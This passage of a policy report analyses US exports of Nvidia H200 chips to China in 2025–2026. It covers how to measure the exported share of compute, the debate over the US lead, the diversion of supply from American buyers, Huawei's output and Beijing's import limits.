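| Chips covered by the export rule | 6.2% (H200 and MI325X) | 16% (all eligible models) |
| Date of the US stock | 2.4% (end of 2026) | 6.2% (end of 2025) |
| US stock or US additions | 6.2% (stock) | 9.3% (additions in 2025) |
| Google's and Amazon's own chips | 6.2% (included) | 8.5% (excluded) |

The figure for orders uses ServerNews's report that Chinese companies had requested more than 2 million H200s by December 2025. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock at the time. These orders would have far exceeded the 50 percent limit, so a share based on them measures Chinese demand rather than the number of chips companies could get.

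The estimates of 0.3 percent for delivered chips and 14 percent for orders use different definitions, so they can both be correct. Combining them into one range would be misleading. Each definition needs its own estimate and margin of error.

Estimates based on totals from different dates can also appear to disagree about measurement. With 72 percent of the world total in the United States, the permitted maximum would be about 8.2 percent of the US stock using the world total of 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, 7.2 percent using Stanford HAI's 17.1 million, and 6.2 percent using the later total of 20 million. All three totals appeared within five months of one another, so "2026 data" could refer to any of them.

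### What a published share should state

Readers can reproduce a published share if it comes with this information:

- The stage at which the author counts exports (approval, sale, shipment or installation), the period they cover, and whether chips in Hong Kong and smuggled chips count.
- The chip models in each half of the ratio, and whether the US half includes Google's and Amazon's own chips.
- The number of exported chips, and the price per chip if the number comes from revenue.
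- The unit of compute, with the bit length and whether the rates are dense.
- The denominator and its date, including whether it is a stock or a year's additions, and whether it counts chips by location or by owner.
- The assumed delay before installation and service life, if the denominator is compute in service.
- The edition of each dataset and the date at which its data end.
- The range for each uncertain input, and which errors the author treats as independent.

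## Why the share is disputed in export-control debates

Both sides of the export debate can cite a correct percentage that supports them. The permitted maximum of 890,000 H200-equivalents is about 6 percent of US compute at the end of 2025 and about 45 percent of China's. Supporters of sales usually compare the exports with US compute, while opponents compare them with China's. The two sides also disagree about whether selling chips to China leaves fewer for American buyers, and whether China would otherwise make its own.

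### Exports are small beside US compute

Officials who defended sales in 2025 mostly compared one chip with another. The Hill reported that July that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stressed that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, the H20. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Neither man's remark included a percentage of US compute, and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS didn't give one either when he told Congress a year later that H200 shipments were trivial, according to Quaggin.

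The argument is stronger when it is about totals, and the best evidence for it comes from opponents of the sales. CNAS accepts that the American lead would widen if US compute kept tripling each year while exports stayed fixed, but says this would only reduce the harm. McGuire considers much larger exports of 3 million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He estimates that these would account for about 9 percent of the computing power Nvidia produces in the first year and 3 percent in the second. His estimate measures compute by TPP, and the 2026 share would be nearer 15 percent at 8-bit rates.

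John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In a July 2025 letter, he wrote that the H20 should be compared with "chips domestically available at a relevant scale in the Chinese market". An old American chip can still be better than any chip China can make in quantity.

Older chips can also still be useful at the frontier. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known GPU clusters used mainly Hopper chips, according to IFP. IFP estimates that a Chinese company could match the performance of a B300 training cluster by using a larger number of H200s, at about 50 percent higher cost.

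#### Comparisons with a single company

Opponents also compare exports with the needs of one AI company, because a single company can train a leading model. CNAS says the maximum permitted exports would provide nearly as much compute as OpenAI had worldwide in late 2025, and twice the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. It considers this enough to train models that match or exceed the best American models at the time.

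These comparisons go out of date as quickly as the share of US compute does:

| Yardstick | Size in H200s | Permitted maximum as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus 2, March 2026 (IAPS) | 280,000 | 3.2 |
| Largest data centre, December 2025 (implied by CNAS) | About 445,000 | 2 |
| Stargate Abilene, March 2026 (Epoch AI) | 510,000 | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's fleet, October 2025 (implied by CNAS) | Slightly over 890,000 | Just under 1 |
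| An "OpenAI-sized" laboratory, early 2026 (IFP) | About 2 million | 0.4 |

One of the two OpenAI figures is about twice the other. OpenAI's growth between the two dates probably explains much of the difference, though the estimates may also use different methods.

A comparison with one company also assumes that one company gets all the chips. IAPS calculates that if DeepSeek received all 890,000, its computing capacity would approach that of the largest individual data centres planned in the United States for 2026. But US officials reportedly limited each buyer to 100,000 H200s, about a fifth of the compute at Abilene, and the large Chinese companies that received chips by November 2026 had about 10,000 each. The limit has less effect if companies rent chips to one another or pass them on, which CNAS says is easy once the chips are in China.

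Even 100,000 chips could matter for running models. IAPS estimates that DeepSeek could use them to serve more than 800 million people a month, about as many as OpenAI reportedly serves. This figure is theoretical and would fall if people used the service heavily or DeepSeek ran a larger model.

IAPS also says the permitted maximum would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 baseline. For 890,000 H200s to have that effect, the baseline would have to be below 360,000. That is close to CNAS's estimate of 390,000 for one year of Chinese production, and far below the 2 million H100e that China already had. IAPS therefore appears to have calculated the increase relative to a year's output rather than China's total processing power.

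Better data would make all these measures more accurate, but it would not show which one to use. If the danger is that China trains one very capable model, compute elsewhere in the United States hardly matters. If the danger is that China catches up in the overall use of AI, the national totals matter more. Even when the concern is a single model, a fixed batch of chips becomes less important over time. McGuire reports that the compute needed for a leading training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a batch just large enough for such a run today would provide about a quarter of the compute needed a year later.

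### Exports shrink the US lead

IFP published the best-known estimates of how far exports could reduce the American advantage in compute from chips made in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, that advantage is 21-fold at 8-bit rates and 49-fold with full use of 4-bit arithmetic. In its summary, IFP says unrestricted H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 1.2-fold and 6.7-fold.

The body of the report gives two narrower ranges, 4.0 to 1.3 times and 6.7 to 2.1 times. IFP mentions 4-bit arithmetic in connection with both, but the higher range must be the one with full 4-bit use, which favours the United States. The lowest figure is 1.2 in the summary and 1.3 in the body, and IFP does not explain the difference.

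The ranges cover nine scenarios with these main assumptions:

- Chinese buyers spend as much as IFP had assumed they would on the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip for China. Because H200 clusters give less training performance for the money, this buys only 70 percent as much compute.
- The Chinese government adds up to $15 billion in subsidies.
- Smugglers still bring some Blackwells into China.
- In some scenarios, factories cannot expand production, so chips for China reduce the number for American buyers.
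- In the 4-bit case, all of Nvidia's 2026 chips for the United States and about half of Google's TPU compute benefit from the faster format.

#### How many H200s the scenarios require

IFP's earlier forecast of Chinese production in 2026 converts to about 600,000 H200s. At 21 times that amount, the United States would get about 12.6 million. If exports took nothing from American buyers, the advantage would be:

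advantage = 12.6 million ÷ (600,000 + H200s exported)

An advantage of 4.0 therefore requires exports of about 2.6 million H200s, and an advantage of 1.3 requires about 9 million. IFP later estimated that when memory is scarce, each exported H200 also reduces the compute available to American buyers by 1.7 H200s' worth. If that were true of every exported H200, the requirements would fall to 1.8 million and 3.9 million. Smuggled Blackwells would lower them a little further.

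Even 1.8 million chips is more than twice the permitted maximum. IFP wrote its report before BIS introduced the 50 percent limit, so it described a policy the government did not adopt. At $27,000 each, 1.8 to 2.6 million chips would cost $49 billion to $70 billion. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the whole Chinese data-centre market at $50 billion for 2025. It also cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $10 billion a year for the H200 alone, which would buy about 370,000 chips at the same price.

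Chinese demand could have supported the mildest scenarios, since companies had reportedly requested more than 2 million H200s. Actual sales in 2026 were far lower. This table applies the same formula to smaller numbers, first with IFP's estimate of the compute Americans would obtain and then with the more recent forecast of 23 million H100e:

| H200s reaching China in 2026 | US advantage, IFP's US figure | US advantage, newer US forecast |
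|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 38 |
| 89,000 (Nvidia's sales to October, at $27,000 each) | 18 | 33 |
| 600,000 (the stockpile in Hong Kong) | 10.5 | 19 |
| 890,000 (the permitted maximum) | 8.5 | 15 |
| 3 million (McGuire's case) | 3.5 | 6.4 |

The maximum scenarios therefore describe 2026 poorly. They are more useful as a warning about what could happen without a limit on volume, or with a limit that covered stronger chips. Mathur reports that Nvidia also asked to sell Blackwells to China, but that the Trump administration did not approve the request. According to IFP (2025), the B30A would have had half the performance of a B300 at half the price. In IFP's most aggressive scenario for that chip, China would have obtained 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

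#### The lead in total compute

All these ratios leave out the chips that each country already had. At the end of 2025, the United States had about 7.2 times as much compute as China (14.4 million against 2.0 million H100e). If the US stock reaches the forecast 37.4 million by the end of 2026 and China adds only IFP's figure of 600,000 from its own factories, the United States will have about 14 times as much compute as China. If China also imports the permitted maximum, the ratio will be about 11. To keep the ratio at 7.2, China would need to import roughly 2.6 million H200s, not counting any new smuggling.

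"Erode" can therefore mean either that the US lead shrinks from one year to the next or that it is smaller than it would have been without the exports. The permitted exports would erode the lead only in the second sense, because it would still be larger than the year before. CNAS can concede that the lead would widen and still object to the sales, because its objection is to the lead that the United States gives up.

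In August 2025, Moolenaar urged the Commerce Department to hold China's total AI compute to 10 percent of the American total, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). He also proposed allowing exports only of chips slightly better than those China could make at scale. In his letter, released by the House Select Committee on China (2025), he warned that even moderately better chips would help Chinese companies compete with American cloud providers and AI laboratories.

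Epoch AI's figures put China's compute at 14 percent of the US total by the end of 2025, already above the target. Excluding smuggled chips lowers the share to about 8 percent. Fast growth in US compute makes the target easier to meet. Under the forecasts above, China could receive the full permitted maximum in 2026 and still end the year with about 9 percent of the US total. But exporting the H200 would break Moolenaar's other condition, because it is much better than Chinese chips.

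Data on deliveries and new data centres can establish how much the ratio changed in a given year. Whether an 11-fold lead is as good as a 14-fold one depends instead on what the extra compute would let either country do.

### Chips for China mean fewer for American buyers

A sale to China could harm the United States by taking a chip from an American customer, even if it barely changed China's position. The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that their sales will not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for those customers. BIS did not explain how to test this. In March 2026, IFP proposed a method that treats chips already in stock separately from chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

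#### Chips already in stock

Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more by early March 2026. That total was slightly more than the roughly 850,000 that CNAS estimates the rule would let China buy, so Nvidia could have reached the limit without making any more. US customers had mostly stopped buying new H200s, and IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting the existing ones would leave them short of chips.

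There were still signs that American buyers wanted H200s. The median price of renting one from a cloud company rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later, and Nvidia said that customers were fully using the Hopper chips already installed. The $27,000 price offered to Chinese buyers was also below the $30,000 to $34,000 that US buyers faced online. But the largest American customers negotiate their own prices and may already have been able to buy H200s for less than $27,000.

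Under IFP's definition, a sale to China is a diversion if even one American customer would buy the chip at the Chinese price but cannot get it. By this strict test, a sale could count as harmful even if hundreds of thousands of chips remained unsold.

#### New production

The case is much stronger for new chips, because an H200 needs space on TSMC's advanced production lines, high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins the memory to the processor, all of which newer American chips also need. Making an extra H200 leaves less for other chips if at least one of these inputs is scarce and would otherwise have gone to an American order.

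Memory gives the simplest example. An H200 uses six stacks, and a B200 uses eight stacks of the same type:

100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

75,000 × 2.27 ≈ 170,000 H100e

If memory suppliers could not increase production, American buyers would lose 1.7 units of compute for each unit that China gained. By the same method, IFP puts the loss at nearly 2 units if the memory would have gone into AMD's MI355X or Amazon's Trainium3, and about 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200.

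The number of B200s given up to make each H200 depends on which part is scarcest. A B200 contains two pieces of silicon and an H200 only one. If silicon were the only limit and the pieces were about the same size, 100,000 H200s would replace 50,000 B200s, and Americans would lose about 1.1 units of computing capacity for each unit exported. IFP calls its figures maximum losses because it assumes that supply is completely fixed.

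Supply was very tight in early 2026. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its most advanced production was about three times its capacity. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold out for the year, and Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from its main customers. The most direct evidence came from Nvidia, which reportedly moved capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, in early March while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that month that H200 production would restart.

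CNAS concludes that exporters could not credibly make the required certification under these conditions. It also points out that the rule protects only American supply, so an exporter may take capacity from customers in allied countries.

The possible loss was still modest in 2026. If the 250,000 H200s made by early March used memory that would otherwise have gone into B200s for the United States, the country lost computing capacity equal to about 425,000 H100s, or roughly 2 percent of what it was forecast to add that year. Refusing to export those H200s would only have left Nvidia free to offer them to other buyers, since the memory in them could not be recovered.

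The argument that making chips for China delays chips for American buyers fails when the factories have spare capacity, and it is weaker for a short production run than for a long one. Nvidia can quickly move memory between its own chips, but TSMC and the memory companies plan far ahead, so Google or Amazon would probably be affected only if H200 production continued for some time. A delay also matters less if the American buyer has no data centre ready for the chips.

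Better data could largely settle this dispute. Nvidia knows its orders, prices and delivery times, and its suppliers know which parts are scarce. BIS can ask for this information, and IFP has drafted questions it could use. Officials would still have to decide how long a delay must be to count as harm, because the rule allows for "normal lead times" without defining them.

### China would replace the chips with its own

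Supporters of sales also argue that a ban helps Huawei, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which can then use the revenue to improve its chips and attract more software developers. In September 2025 Sacks wrote, in a post reproduced by Webull, that China was "not desperate for our chips" and intended to compete worldwide. Kessler said in January 2026 that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia had warned investors it might "effectively be foreclosed" from China's data-centre market if it could not offer a competitive chip that Washington would approve.

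Software is an important part of this argument because developers who write for Nvidia's chips use its CUDA software, and moving their work to Huawei's system takes time and money. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach found that Chinese commentators who oppose buying H200s make the same point, fearing that purchases would deepen the dependence Huang and Sacks hoped for.

#### How much Huawei can make

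McGuire disputes that Huawei can soon replace Nvidia. He estimates that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These estimates use a deliberately generous assumption that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips and produces less than 3 percent as much compute as Nvidia, falling to 1 percent by 2027. The percentages fall even though Huawei makes more chips each year, because Nvidia's output and chip performance both grow faster.

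The generous case for 2025 was 800,000 Huawei chips, which McGuire described as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about that many. Measured by 8-bit computing capacity, those chips equalled about 6 percent of Nvidia's output.

Forecasts for 2026 differ by a factor of ten. In the next table, a 910C counts as 0.8 of an H100, and McGuire's forecasts are converted using his own percentages.

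| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, cited by CNAS | 300,000 | 240,000 |
| Bloomberg, cited by CNAS | 700,000 | 580,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 670,000 |
| McGuire, generous case | 2 million | 1.3 million |
| "A few million", taken as 3 million | 3 million | 2.4 million |

The House Select Committee on China (2025) cites the last forecast, taken from Bloomberg, in a December 2025 letter. The committee answers that total compute is the decisive measure and that China remains far behind on it. On McGuire's figures, 3 million 910Cs would indeed be only about 7 percent of Nvidia's output, but they would provide 2.7 times as much compute as the H200s that the rule allows. If SemiAnalysis's forecast is used instead, the permitted exports would be 3.7 times Huawei's output.

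The main uncertainty is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have enough silicon for as many as 1.5 million chip dies in 2025 but only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. CNAS says Chinese production could be much higher than it expects if China overcomes the memory shortage.

As long as China cannot make enough chips to meet demand, imports should add to its compute rather than replace Chinese production. IFP argues that exports would also do little to slow Huawei, because Beijing can require companies to buy domestic chips. In that case, refusing exports lowers China's compute in the short run, while allowing them creates less long-term dependence than supporters of exports expect.

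#### Beijing's limits on imports

By December 2025 Sacks doubted that China would accept the chips. "They're rejecting our chips", he said in Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025), and he attributed this to a desire for "semiconductor independence". If he was right, Beijing's import policy determines the volume of exports unless Beijing wants more chips than the American limit allows.

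Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) makes the fullest case for this view, giving four reasons for Beijing's reluctance. Chinese officials want to build up the domestic chip industry, even if AI companies have to use weaker chips for a time. They also remember that Washington approved the H20 and then blocked it. They think Chinese engineers can make up for weaker chips with better designs, and they care more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. Brookings compares the policy with how China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while a Chinese network, UnionPay, grew strong enough to compete.

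Reported import plans shrank during 2026. Wang and Delach write that early in the year China had authorised 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but the companies had not placed firm orders. By July the total under discussion was reportedly below 200,000. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August China was approving imports case by case and requiring companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland. In November, CNA reported that Beijing had still not approved large imports.

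Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to October, according to CBS News, so Brookings went too far in June when it wrote that American companies had "exactly zero market share" there and no prospect of recovery. But Brookings was right that sales would fall short of what Washington allowed. McGuire had called China's refusal of the H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic. That explanation has become harder to accept for American chips in general, because Beijing has kept its restrictions for more than a year even though Chinese companies badly want the chips. Bargaining may still be one of Beijing's motives.

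The 2026 share was small largely because China refused the chips, which weakens it as evidence that exports are harmless. China could reverse that decision, and the H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong could then enter the mainland quickly.

Import limits also do not stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Brookings considers this renting marginal, while IFP has estimated that it supplies 24 percent of China's AI compute. Records from data centres in Malaysia and Singapore could show which view is more accurate.

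Huawei's production should become clear within a year or two. It will be much harder to learn whether American sales would have slowed it, because nobody can observe how Huawei would have developed under the opposite policy. Even with good evidence, governments would have to weigh the compute China gains now against the market American companies might keep later.
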